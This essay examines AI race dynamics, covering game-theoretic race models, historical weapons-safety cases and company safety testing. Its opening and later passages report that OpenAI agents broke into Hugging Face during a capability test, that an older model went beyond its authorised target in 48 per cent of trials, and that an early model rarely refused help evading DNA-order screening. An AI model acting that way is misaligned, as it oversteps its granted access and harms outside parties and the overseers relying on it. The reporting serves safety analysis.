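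Companies already sell control as a feature. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. An older model without its usual safeguards did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But the test was OpenAI's own, and less than a month later the company shelved the next Astra, partly for going beyond its instructions. Progress on this kind of control evidently does not carry over automatically from one model to the next.

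### Whether giving up regulation buys security

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (August 2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues against the view that a state should win the AI race first and fix problems later. That view assumes that every month gained does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Abiri argues that this can be right only if a lead gained by deregulating lasts, regulation slows developers enough to matter, and being first adds more security than hasty development takes away.

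Abiri argues against a lasting lead by citing how fast China caught up. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Over a similar period, the gap on a common test of general knowledge fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3. China narrowed these gaps even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI, and American companies attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China.

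These figures are old by the standards of the field, and they exaggerate the convergence. When two models both approach full marks on a test, the gap between them must shrink, even if they differ widely on harder problems. It is also easier to copy a leader than to overtake one, so a rival that always catches up may still always be second. A thin lead also complicates Abiri's side of the argument, because although it is less valuable, a short delay for safety could be enough to lose it. Abiri concedes that if even a year's lead brought decisive military benefits, the sacrifice might be rational.

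The evidence that regulation slows development little is weaker. Abiri cites the American drug regulator, whose median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let it charge companies fees and set fixed deadlines, while approvals rose. A British scheme that let financial firms test products under supervision cut the time to authorisation by 40 per cent. Both examples compare regulation with slower regulation rather than with no regulation. A review of 9.9 months would be nearly four times as long as the interval between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Abiri also presents a survey showing that investors want regulatory clarity as early evidence on AI, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

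The article itself contains a counterexample, the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened the rules for American banks after the 2008 financial crisis. The act raised the sector's costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. Abiri concludes that how a state regulates matters more than whether it does. That is probably true of most rules, but OpenAI's two-week pause and its bill for monitoring show that some controls on frontier AI do slow a company down, even when it designs them itself.

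Abiri considers security dangers over different periods. The near-term danger is deception that is easy to produce, such as the fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly pushed share prices down in May 2023. Within a few years AI may help more people make biological weapons, and later there is the danger of systems that nobody controls. The remedies for the first two dangers include labels on synthetic media, liability for platforms and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They are sensible, but few of them would slow a frontier laboratory much, so a state could adopt them all and keep racing. One state's rules also cannot bind a foreign intelligence service that runs its own model.

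"Win first and tidy up later" needs all three assumptions, so it fails if leads do not last, however much regulation slows a state down. Abiri's criticism does not refute a more modest position. A government that has given up hope of permanent dominance may still fear being a year behind, and then it matters how much each safety measure slows it down.

### Whom the safety protects

Competition rewards whoever provides safety measures that protect a system's users, such as measures that keep an agent from lying to a customer about its progress.

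Other safety work mainly protects people other than the customer. SecureBio tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra would help people evade the checks that stop them from ordering dangerous DNA. An early version, running without the separate filters that OpenAI normally adds, rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every time. Few customers would have noticed the difference, so a rival that skipped this work would have lost few customers.

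Catalini and colleagues describe the general problem: a company that deploys agents it has not checked keeps the gains and spreads the risk over everyone else. The safety framework that OpenAI adopted in April 2025 takes rivals into account openly. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", the company wrote, in a line that Fortune (2025) reports critics singled out. A state has more reason than a company to care, because many of the people at risk are its own citizens. But a pandemic or an uncontrolled AI system would not stop at the border. The state would bear only part of the harm, while it would keep whatever military advantage it had gained by hurrying. (Some race models add that safer technology tempts its owners to take more risks.)

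### Three older cases

States faced the same choice in earlier weapons programmes. Three cases are too few to show how often states put rivalry ahead of safety, but these three differ in what states had to give up for safety and in whom an accident would have hurt.

In July 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set off a runaway reaction in the air's nitrogen and burn the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the meeting, travelled to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, one of the heads of the American project. They believed they were racing Nazi Germany, but Compton wrote in a 1956 memoir that it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Hans Bethe soon found that Teller's assumptions were wrong, and further calculations before the first test in July 1945 supported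 him by showing that a heated patch of air would lose energy faster than the reactions could supply it.

Rivalry had little effect on the Manhattan Project's early check of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The check took some theorists' time but delayed nothing, and anyone who might have skipped it would also have died if a bomb had ignited the air. But secrecy kept outsiders from checking the work, and the main written report, which still called for more research, came only in August 1946. The physicists were right about the atmosphere, but bomb designers later overlooked how one form of lithium would react. As a result, an American hydrogen bomb exploded in March 1954 with about two and a half times the expected force, and its fallout reached inhabited islands.

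The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city in the Urals, went the other way. On 2 April 1979 spores escaped from a military plant and drifted south over a residential district. Matthew Meselson and colleagues, who traced the victims in a 1994 article in *Science*, counted at least 66 deaths. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, wrote that a worker had removed a clogged filter, and that the next shift started the machines without a new one. (Alibek puts this on the last Friday of March, and other writers also misdate the release.)

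The plant had a filter because its staff knew how dangerous the spores were, and there is no evidence that American pressure made anybody forget it. Rivalry did matter before and after the accident. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty that bans biological weapons, but it kept a secret programme, partly because its officials believed that the Americans were cheating too. To protect the secret, the authorities blamed the outbreak on tainted meat and withheld facts that local doctors needed. Moscow admitted the military's role only in 1992. According to Alibek, production moved to Kazakhstan and grew. The accident made the people of Sverdlovsk hardly any safer, and those who decided to continue the programme did not live downwind of it.

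The United States was slow to put locks on its nuclear weapons. In December 1960 members of a congressional committee toured bases in Europe and saw American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with a lone American sentry as the main barrier to their use. Engineers already had a workable idea for a lock that would open only with a code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for the weapons in Europe, about eight years after the first weapons had arrived there.

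Many officers objected that during a Soviet attack a lock might jam or the code might come too late. Rivalry had created the danger by putting the bombs close to the front and on constant alert, and it was also the best argument against the locks. The forces that expected to fire within minutes delayed the longest. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, wrote in 2004 that the air force had kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles set to all zeros until 1977 so that nothing could hold up a launch. The air force has denied that it ever used such a code. The navy's missile submarines had no comparable lock until the 1990s.

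## Models of how much safety rival states choose

OpenAI gave up some speed for safety in August and September 2026. Nobody can observe how much more it, or the United States, would have given up without a rival. Game theorists try to work out such comparisons with mathematical models. They specify what each rival knows, wants and can choose, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no rival can gain by changing only its own choice. They can then vary one feature at a time, such as how much the rivals dislike each other, to see how it changes how much safety they choose.

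All three models concern a powerful technology that rivals want to have first. In each model, precautions reduce performance, and a disaster harms both the winner and the loser.

### A race that the top score always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI. The AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk depends only on the winner's safety level.

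A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e is the team's enmity, meaning how much worse it finds a rival's safe victory than its own. At an enmity of 0, the team does not care who wins. At 0.4, it finds a rival's victory 40 per cent as bad as a disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*), and at 1 it finds the two equally bad. The model leaves out teams that would rather have a disaster than see a rival win.

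Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. If it chooses safety s, the laggard has two options:

- It can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − e)s to it.
- It can overtake. To do so it has to make up the whole lead by cutting precautions, so its own safety must fall to just below s − Δ. It then wins, which is worth about s − Δ.

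Overtaking pays if s − Δ is more than (1 − e)s, which is the same as s being more than Δ/e. The leader's payoff rises with its own safety, so it goes up to that limit and stops:

leader's safety = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1

A state with a lead of 0.2 could adopt a fifth of full safety and still tie with a rival that took no precautions.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
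| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

At an enmity of 0.5, a leader that chose a safety level above 0.4 would lose. If it chose 0.7, for example, the laggard would get 0.35 by letting it win, but almost 0.5 by cutting its own safety to just under 0.5 and overtaking. If the leader chooses 0.4, both options are worth 0.2 to the laggard, and it stays behind. The laggard never wins in this equilibrium, but its threat to overtake creates all of the risk. Both teams would prefer a race in which everyone was completely safe, since the leader would get 1 instead of 0.4 and the laggard 0.5 instead of 0.2. But if the leader were completely safe, the laggard could cut its own safety to just under 0.8 and win.

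Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk over all the capabilities that chance might hand out, under three assumptions about what the teams know. For two teams, their formulas give these figures:

| Enmity | Maximum capability μ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
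| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Teams are safest when they don't know even their own capability, because each precaution they drop then gains them only a little on average. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks. The winner is still dangerous only if both teams are weak, because a strong team would have beaten a weak one while taking more care. When both capabilities are public, the danger comes from a close race, however strong the two teams are. A higher μ reduces the chance that both teams are weak much faster than it reduces the chance that they are close. Doubling μ from 2 to 4 therefore cuts the risk to a quarter with private knowledge, but only to about half with public knowledge.

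In the last row of the table, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, which can happen when enmity and μ are both low. The finding that information raises risk therefore holds in general only when the comparison is with complete ignorance. Such ignorance was easier to imagine in 2013, when nobody knew how hard it would be to build powerful AI. Laboratories that can test their models against a rival's every few weeks cannot return to it.

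The model's weakest assumption is that the team with the top score always wins, so in a close race the smallest cut in safety can decide the winner. Two equally capable teams that know they are equal take no precautions, since Δ/e is then 0, even if their enmity is only 0.01. It is hard to believe that teams with so little enmity would bring on a certain disaster.

### Adding luck

In the model of Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, the better performer can lose. The players are now two states that want a dangerous military technology, such as an advanced AI system. Capability and safety work as before, and a state's performance k is its capability minus its safety. State i's expected payoff against state j is

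u(i) = s(i) × Pr(i wins) + (1 − e) × s(j) × Pr(j wins)

Each state thus gets the full prize if it wins safely, a reduced one if its rival does, and nothing after a disaster. The chance of winning follows a logistic contest function:

Pr(i wins) = exp(m·k(i)) / [exp(m·k(i)) + exp(m·k(j))]

The race's decisiveness, m, is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A state whose performance is 0.2 better than its rival's wins half the time when m is 0, 73 per cent of the time when m is 5, and 98 per cent when m is 20. As m grows without limit, luck stops affecting the outcome and the model becomes the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

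Two equally capable states show why decisiveness is dangerous. If one of them gives up a sliver of safety, its chance of winning rises by m/4 times the sliver. Winning instead of losing is worth e × s to it, so the cut brings in m × e × s/4 per unit. The cost is that the state would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now has a more dangerous technology, which costs it 1/2 per unit. The two balance when

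s = 2/(m × e), or 1 if that is more than 1

At an enmity of 1, equal states take full precautions when m is 2, half of the full precautions when m is 4, and a tenth when m is 20. The near-friends, with an enmity of 0.01, now take full precautions unless m is above 200.

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when states know only their own capabilities, or no one's, risk always rises with decisiveness unless the risk is zero. When capabilities are public, they prove only that a race without luck is riskier than a race of pure luck. In their simulations of that case, risk climbs steeply with m, then falls slightly once m is above 20. The general claim is therefore that risk usually rises with decisiveness.

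Publishing capabilities can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on whether states learn that they are close or far apart. With a decisiveness of 5 and an enmity of 0.9, two states that learn they are equal choose a safety level of 0.44, so the risk is 56 per cent. If one state learns that it is ahead by 1, it takes full precautions. The laggard chooses a safety level of about 0.34 but wins only 16 per cent of the time, so the total risk is about 10 per cent. If luck played no part, the equal pair would face certain disaster and the unequal pair no risk. Luck therefore adds some risk to lopsided races but greatly reduces it in close ones, which are the races that make public knowledge of capabilities dangerous.

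Luck improves safety less when capabilities are private. When luck matters more, a state that knows it is level with its rival sees that a small cut in safety adds less to its chances of winning, so it restores its precautions quickly. A state that knows only its own strength is probably some distance from its rival, where a small cut never added much, so it changes its behaviour more slowly. Luck also lets a weak and careless state beat a strong one. In the main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above it. Complete ignorance is at least as safe as private knowledge at every m.

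In an extension, the loser's precautions also affect the risk, as they would if both states tested dangerous systems along the way. This makes the race more dangerous. Each state gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it takes fewer precautions, and the likely loser is often the less careful of the two. The extension seems to fit AI better than the basic model does, because a laboratory's agents can break into another company even if the laboratory is behind.

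The paper's historical examples are a weak point. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues read this as a case of a state taking risks because it wrongly thought it was behind. The episode shows that a mistaken belief can speed up a build-up, but missile counts don't measure how safe the missiles were. They also cite the first atomic test as a case of safety being reduced as the race became more decisive. This example fits poorly because the check on whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere caused no delay.

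For a question about transparency, the least realistic assumption is that someone else decides what the states know, because real states and companies choose what to reveal and rivals draw conclusions from the choice. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that has proof of a dangerous capability and can warn the public about it. The warning contains no direct information about the laboratory's general progress, but advanced projects find such dangers more often, so a rival that fully believes the warning may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this reaction, and they stay silent more often. If a laboratory's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident, voluntary warnings still lower the overall risk, because the laboratory warns only when it expects the warning to do more good than the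 rival's reaction does harm. If outsiders reward reporting, voluntary warnings may no longer lower the overall risk.

### The laggard that cannot wait

In both models above, each rival chooses only once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a draft paper, models two states that have time to wait and learn. Each state's knowledge of the technology is at level 1, 2 or 3, and both can see the other's level. In every period, a state may wait or use any version of the technology it knows how to build. The most powerful of these is also the one it understands least, and carries the highest risk of disaster. At the end of each period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up. At level 3, it has mastered the technology and can win without any risk.

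The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 in a disaster. An attempt can also fail without causing a disaster, in which case the race continues.

If the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, the laggard has only a crude version, which it barely understands. If it waits, it may learn to use that version more safely, but the leader may win in the meantime. A simplified single round shows when the laggard will gamble on using the crude version now. In this round, the leader is sure to win if the laggard waits. Suppose the crude version has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 14 per cent chance of winning. The other 75 per cent of the time it does nothing, and the leader wins.

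| Enmity | Cost of waiting | Cost of gambling | Laggard's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.11 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.335 | Wait |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.11 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.56 | Gamble |

The full model gives a similar rule. The laggard gambles if enmity is high and its crude version has a decent chance of working. If the crude version is nearly useless, the laggard gives up no matter how high the enmity. Stafford and colleagues compare the gambling laggard to a runner near the end of a race who is close enough to win by cutting a corner but too far behind to win otherwise.

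If such a laggard catches up, it becomes more careful, because at level 2 it can use the same crude version while understanding it better. A close race can then be safer than one with a clear leader. The leader may also take more risks while the gap lasts, since winning quickly is one way to stop the laggard from causing a disaster. If enmity is lower or the laggard is weaker, the laggard instead holds back while it is behind, and the danger rises when it catches up.

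In the same model, a safety improvement can backfire through what economists call risk compensation, where people do more of an activity or take less care when it becomes safer. Stafford and colleagues analyse a race between a leader and a laggard with an enmity of 0.3, and vary the risk of disaster from each use of a state's most powerful version. Above about 20 per cent, both states hold off, and use an older, better understood version if the laggard catches up. Below about 17 per cent, both use the most powerful version they have at every stage.

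If researchers reduce this risk from 22 per cent to 16 per cent and the example's other settings stay the same, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4 per cent to about 17 per cent. Further reductions lower that chance, because the states have already abandoned all caution, but even a reduction to 6 per cent would leave it above the original 4 per cent. Militaries that have so far held back from fully autonomous weapons for fear of errors might likewise become less cautious after a partial fix.

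Safety work is most likely to backfire in this way when enmity is low. Bitter rivals already use their most dangerous versions, so making those versions safer reduces the risk. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back a small safety advance until they can offer a large one. This advice is risky for AI because nobody knows where the thresholds lie or whether a given rivalry is above or below them.

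The model assumes that nothing can go wrong until a state decides to use the technology, so a state can safely wait forever while it continues its research. This assumption fits AI worst. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of what they could do. If research itself is dangerous, a state that delays using the technology but keeps developing it may still run much of the risk it means to avoid. The model's assumption that the technology becomes perfectly safe at level 3 is also doubtful, but it matters less because dropping it leaves the results largely the same.

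### Where the implications conflict

| | A larger lead | Public knowledge of capabilities | Higher enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Safer, until the leader is completely safe | More dangerous than ignorance; often more dangerous than private knowledge | More dangerous |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Usually safer | Safer than private knowledge unless the race is very decisive | More dangerous |
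| Stafford and colleagues | More dangerous than a tie if enmity is high and the laggard is capable, otherwise safer | Not compared, since both states always know | Never safer |

The models differ most on the effect of a moderate lead. In the two models with a single choice, catching up only improves the laggard's chance of winning, and the leader has to drop precautions to stay ahead. In the model with waiting, the laggard also learns to use the technology more safely as it catches up. Which is closer to AI depends on whether laboratories get better at controlling AI as they make it more capable. The record at OpenAI is discouraging, since GPT-6.2 Astra was more capable than GPT-6 Astra but about as well aligned. If that is typical, a laggard that catches up will be more capable without being much more careful, which weakens the case for preferring a close race.

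In all three models, a very large lead is fairly safe. But a government that tries to widen its lead may also raise enmity. In the formula Δ/e, if the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.4 while enmity grows from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety stays at 0.4. American chip controls could have this effect if they slow Chinese laboratories but also convince Beijing that an American victory would be a disaster for China.

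The disagreement about transparency is mostly about how much luck affects who wins the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race is not very decisive while a field is young and nobody knows which approach will work, and becomes more decisive as progress becomes predictable. In 2023 they put AI in the early stage, partly because experts thought transformative AI was decades away. Those estimates are now much shorter, so by their own reasoning AI has moved towards the range where public knowledge does harm. Nobody has measured m for AI, so we don't know whether it is above or below 6.

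"Transparency" can also mean telling a rival how far along you are, which affects how hard it competes, or telling it how your system works, which can make it a more capable competitor or a safer one. All of these results assume that rivals cannot respond to each other by slowing down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two companies that can race or pause as they watch each other. It finds that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company that starts racing can build a lead before its rival notices.

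On enmity there is no conflict, and this makes it the most useful of the three results for policy. Enmity in these models measures two things at once, how hostile the rivals are and how much the loser stands to lose. Two friendly states could have high enmity in this sense if the winner would dominate the other for good, and two hostile ones could have low enmity if the country in second place kept most of the benefits. A state can therefore reduce it without liking its rival any better. Bova and colleagues study a promise by companies to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If every rival pledged half the prize to purposes that all of them valued as much as their own victory, an enmity of 1 would act like an enmity of 0.5. For a lead of 0.2, the risk would fall from 80 to 60 per cent. The difficulty is that the loser has to believe that the winner will pay, and a state that had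 just won lasting dominance would be hard to sue. (A pact to share knowledge, if it held, would reduce both the lead and what the loser has to fear.)

### What the numbers rest on

All three models deduce their results from assumptions. Nobody has fitted them to data on AI programmes, so their percentages show only how the parts of each model affect one another. All three also assume that states know how dangerous each choice is. A government that regards loss of control as science fiction would underestimate the danger and take more risk than the models predict.

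Later work has more detailed numbers, but they have a similar status. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three racing companies get through a critical stretch of AI development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. Gan took the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at that speed. Gan writes that the figures "are not estimates of any lab's capabilities or of catastrophe risk".

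The nearest thing to a test is an online experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which paired participants as rival companies. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it forward one and a half steps and immediately paid more. The player who got further won a prize, but the more often the winner had chosen Unsafe, the more likely they were to lose all their earnings in a setback. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

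Neither of the two effects the researchers had predicted appeared. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 per cent, and a separate test of players' appetite for risk did not predict their choices. When the researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the clearest was imitation. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

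Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, which is consistent with the idea that laggards gamble out of desperation. The evidence for this is weaker, because the result was barely statistically significant in the full analysis and not significant when the researchers excluded each player's first move. The experiment also differed from the three models in that a setback harmed only the player who took the risk, whereas a disaster in the models harms both sides. Stafford and colleagues examined a version in which a disaster harms only the side that causes it. They found that a laggard still gambles under similar conditions, but a leader no longer has a reason to hurry to prevent its rival's accident.

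## Whether restraint can be in a state's own interest

The three main race models leave no room for a bargain in which both states hold back. Many people think such a bargain would fail anyway because AI competition is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to joint defection. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at RAND in 1950. In the usual story, police question two suspects separately. Each gains by betraying the other, so both talk and end up worse off than if they had kept silent.

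In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but not if it expects the other to defect. The name "stag hunt" comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though any of them can catch a rabbit alone. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), think global AI competition is more like a stag hunt than a race. Katzke and Futerman reach a similar view of superintelligence.

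### Two games in one table

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from a published model. Two equally capable states each decide whether to pause or race to superintelligence. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. If both pause, they build it safely later, and each has an even chance of being first. If at least one races, there is a 15 per cent chance of a disaster worth −C to each state. A state that races while its rival pauses wins unless the disaster happens.

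| What the two states do | Payoff to the first state | If C is 1 | If C is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Both race | 0.425 − 0.15C | 0.275 | −0.175 |
| It pauses, the rival races | −0.15C | −0.15 | −0.60 |

When C is 1, a state whose rival pauses gets 0.70 by racing and 0.50 by pausing. It should therefore race whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When C is 4, racing against a pausing rival yields only 0.25, so the state would rather pause too. Racing and pausing against a pausing rival yield the same payoff when 0.85 − 0.15C equals 0.5, at a C of about 2.33, and above that value the game is a trust dilemma.

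Racing remains the best reply to racing at every value of C. If the rival races, the 15 per cent risk already exists, and a state that joins in gains a chance of winning. A government can be terrified of superintelligence and still race towards it because it expects its rival to. Two states in a trust dilemma may therefore end up in the same race as two states in a prisoner's dilemma, and an observer could not tell from their behaviour which game they were playing.

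The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma differ in how much reassurance can achieve. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state races even if it is certain that its rival has paused. In the trust dilemma with a C of 4, it pauses if it thinks its rival is more than 63 per cent likely to pause. That threshold rises to 81 per cent at a C of 3 and falls to 27 per cent at a C of 10.

All this assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If the risk were 25 per cent with two states racing and 15 per cent with one, a state with a C above 3.75 would do better to pause even if its rival raced.

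### The dispute over which game it is

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, uses the same game with a different payoff scale. Each side gets 0 if nobody builds superintelligence, and victory is as good as defeat is bad. If a disaster is k times as bad as victory is good, the game is a trust dilemma when the risk of disaster is above 1/(1 + k).

If losing control of superintelligence is as bad as winning the race is good, restraint is in a state's interest only when the risk of losing control exceeds 50 per cent. If it is 9 times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1 per cent. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more. By their estimates, an agreement not to build superintelligence could be stable if losing control is at least nine times as bad as winning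 is good.

Nobody can measure k, and it may differ between a state's leaders and its citizens. A reader of the essay objected that superintelligence might let an ageing leader live for centuries. Such a leader might value victory almost as much as avoiding disaster.

The essay also correctly points out that the fear of losing never turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. A state that knows its rival has paused has no defeat to fear. But states are rarely certain of this, and the worse defeat would be, the surer a state must be of its rival's restraint for pausing to be in its own interest. In the example with a C of 4, where defeat is as bad as victory is good, the state needs to be 63 per cent sure. If defeat were three times as bad, it would need to be 77 per cent sure.

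Hunter Ash, an opponent of a pause whom the essay quotes at length, argues that nuclear deterrence is the wrong comparison. A state can own nuclear weapons without firing them, and can strike back if attacked. People who fear superintelligence think that building it is the same act as using it. If a rival builds it in secret and keeps it under control, the victim has no way to retaliate. Ash concludes that only a risk of disaster well above 50 per cent could justify holding back. That figure is right only if disaster is no worse than victory is good, but his point about retaliation still holds. A state in a trust dilemma has to be sure it can trust its rival before holding back, since it may be unable to respond if it is wrong.

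Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a related objection in 2024. He argued that governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also see what they could gain from it, and that a state that falls months behind might never catch up. He thinks states would be too tempted to break out of a treaty. In the terms of the game, taking AI more seriously raises both the value of winning and the harm expected from disaster, so k need not rise.

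*Why AGI is not like climate change* adds that the game stays a prisoner's dilemma as long as both players believe they can race and win. That belief could be false, since racing makes it less likely that the winner can control what it builds, but researchers would have to show this with evidence. Much of the public argument is instead about one country pausing alone, which is a mistake in both games if the other country is determined to race. *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a satire in which an opponent of a pause keeps attacking that proposal.

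### Once, or round after round

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) allow the country that loses the race to share in the benefits. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects risk. The model assumes that exactly one of them will build AGI, so restraint here means building it more carefully, not giving it up. The country that builds AGI gets A and the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the slower country's chance of winning the race is x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, each country's payoff falls by c.

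A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if that extra chance is worth more than the cost:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Otherwise it is what they call a coordination game, with the same structure as the trust dilemma. Suppose A is 10, B is 4, x is 0.2 and c is 1. Accelerating alone then gains a country 1.8, which is more than c, so each country accelerates. If the country in second place got 8 instead of 4, the gain would fall to 0.6, which is less than c, and joint restraint would be stable. It would also be stable if accelerating barely improved a country's chances of coming first.

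Because countries make this decision repeatedly, Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for an unknown number of rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, both countries benefit from ordinary progress. In one version, the countries agree to keep to the baseline pace, and if either accelerates, both accelerate from then on, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger.

Take the first set of numbers again, which gave a prisoner's dilemma in a single round. Suppose that in each round without AGI, joint restraint earns each country 0.1 more than joint acceleration would, and a country that accelerates alone earns 0.5 more than under joint acceleration. Their formula then gives:

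| Chance of AGI in each round | Gain from breaking the agreement | Loss from breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.63 | 1.90 |
| 50% | 1.15 | 1.10 |

An agreement to restrain AGI development is easier to keep if governments make it early. When AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, a state that cheats has little chance of building it before the other side responds, and then has to live with a dangerous race. When AGI is close, the cheating state may build it before any punishment begins. If timelines are as short as many researchers now think, governments have little time left to make an early agreement.

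The advantage of an early agreement depends on restraint bringing greater benefits than acceleration in the meantime. If joint acceleration instead gave each country 0.2 more per round than joint restraint, the agreement would fail in both rows of the table. AI companies evidently expect speed to benefit at least themselves. The grim trigger works only if each country can detect when the other accelerates, as Abraham and colleagues stress, and a single false alarm would end the agreement for good. The model also assumes that both countries estimate the risk equally, but Washington and Beijing may estimate it differently.

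*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, models a game in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. In a single round, both countries choose sabotage, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Repeated play makes the rivalry worse, as do powerful new weapons and the option of striking first. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

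### A pause that needs no trust

Trust would be unnecessary if a state did better by pausing even against a rival that raced. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, show when that could happen. Their model of two states has four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all) and plays the same part as enmity in the earlier models.
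- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, falls on both states. A safe victory is worth 1, and C can be much larger than that.
- The uncertainty, σ, makes it harder to predict who will win.

A state that pauses takes full precautions, while one that races gains speed but has a 15 per cent chance of causing disaster if it wins. The model has four possible outcomes. In "Preemption", both states race. In "Trust", it is stable for both to race or for both to pause. In "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, and in "Safe Harmony", both pause. The ranges of C below follow from their formulas.

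| Situation | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Never | Above 2.2 |
| Equal states, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Never | Above 5.9 |
| A lead of 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

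Safe Harmony is possible because a careful state can still win by luck. In the first row, a state that pauses against a racing rival wins 18 per cent of the time, and its victory carries no danger. Pausing cuts the overall risk of disaster from 15 per cent to about 12. If C is above 8.9, that reduction outweighs the lower chance of victory, so neither state needs to trust the other. As σ falls towards zero, the chance of a lucky win disappears. For equal states with a W of 1, the result is then the same as in the earlier example, where the dividing line is 2.33 and pausing against a racing rival is never in a state's interest.

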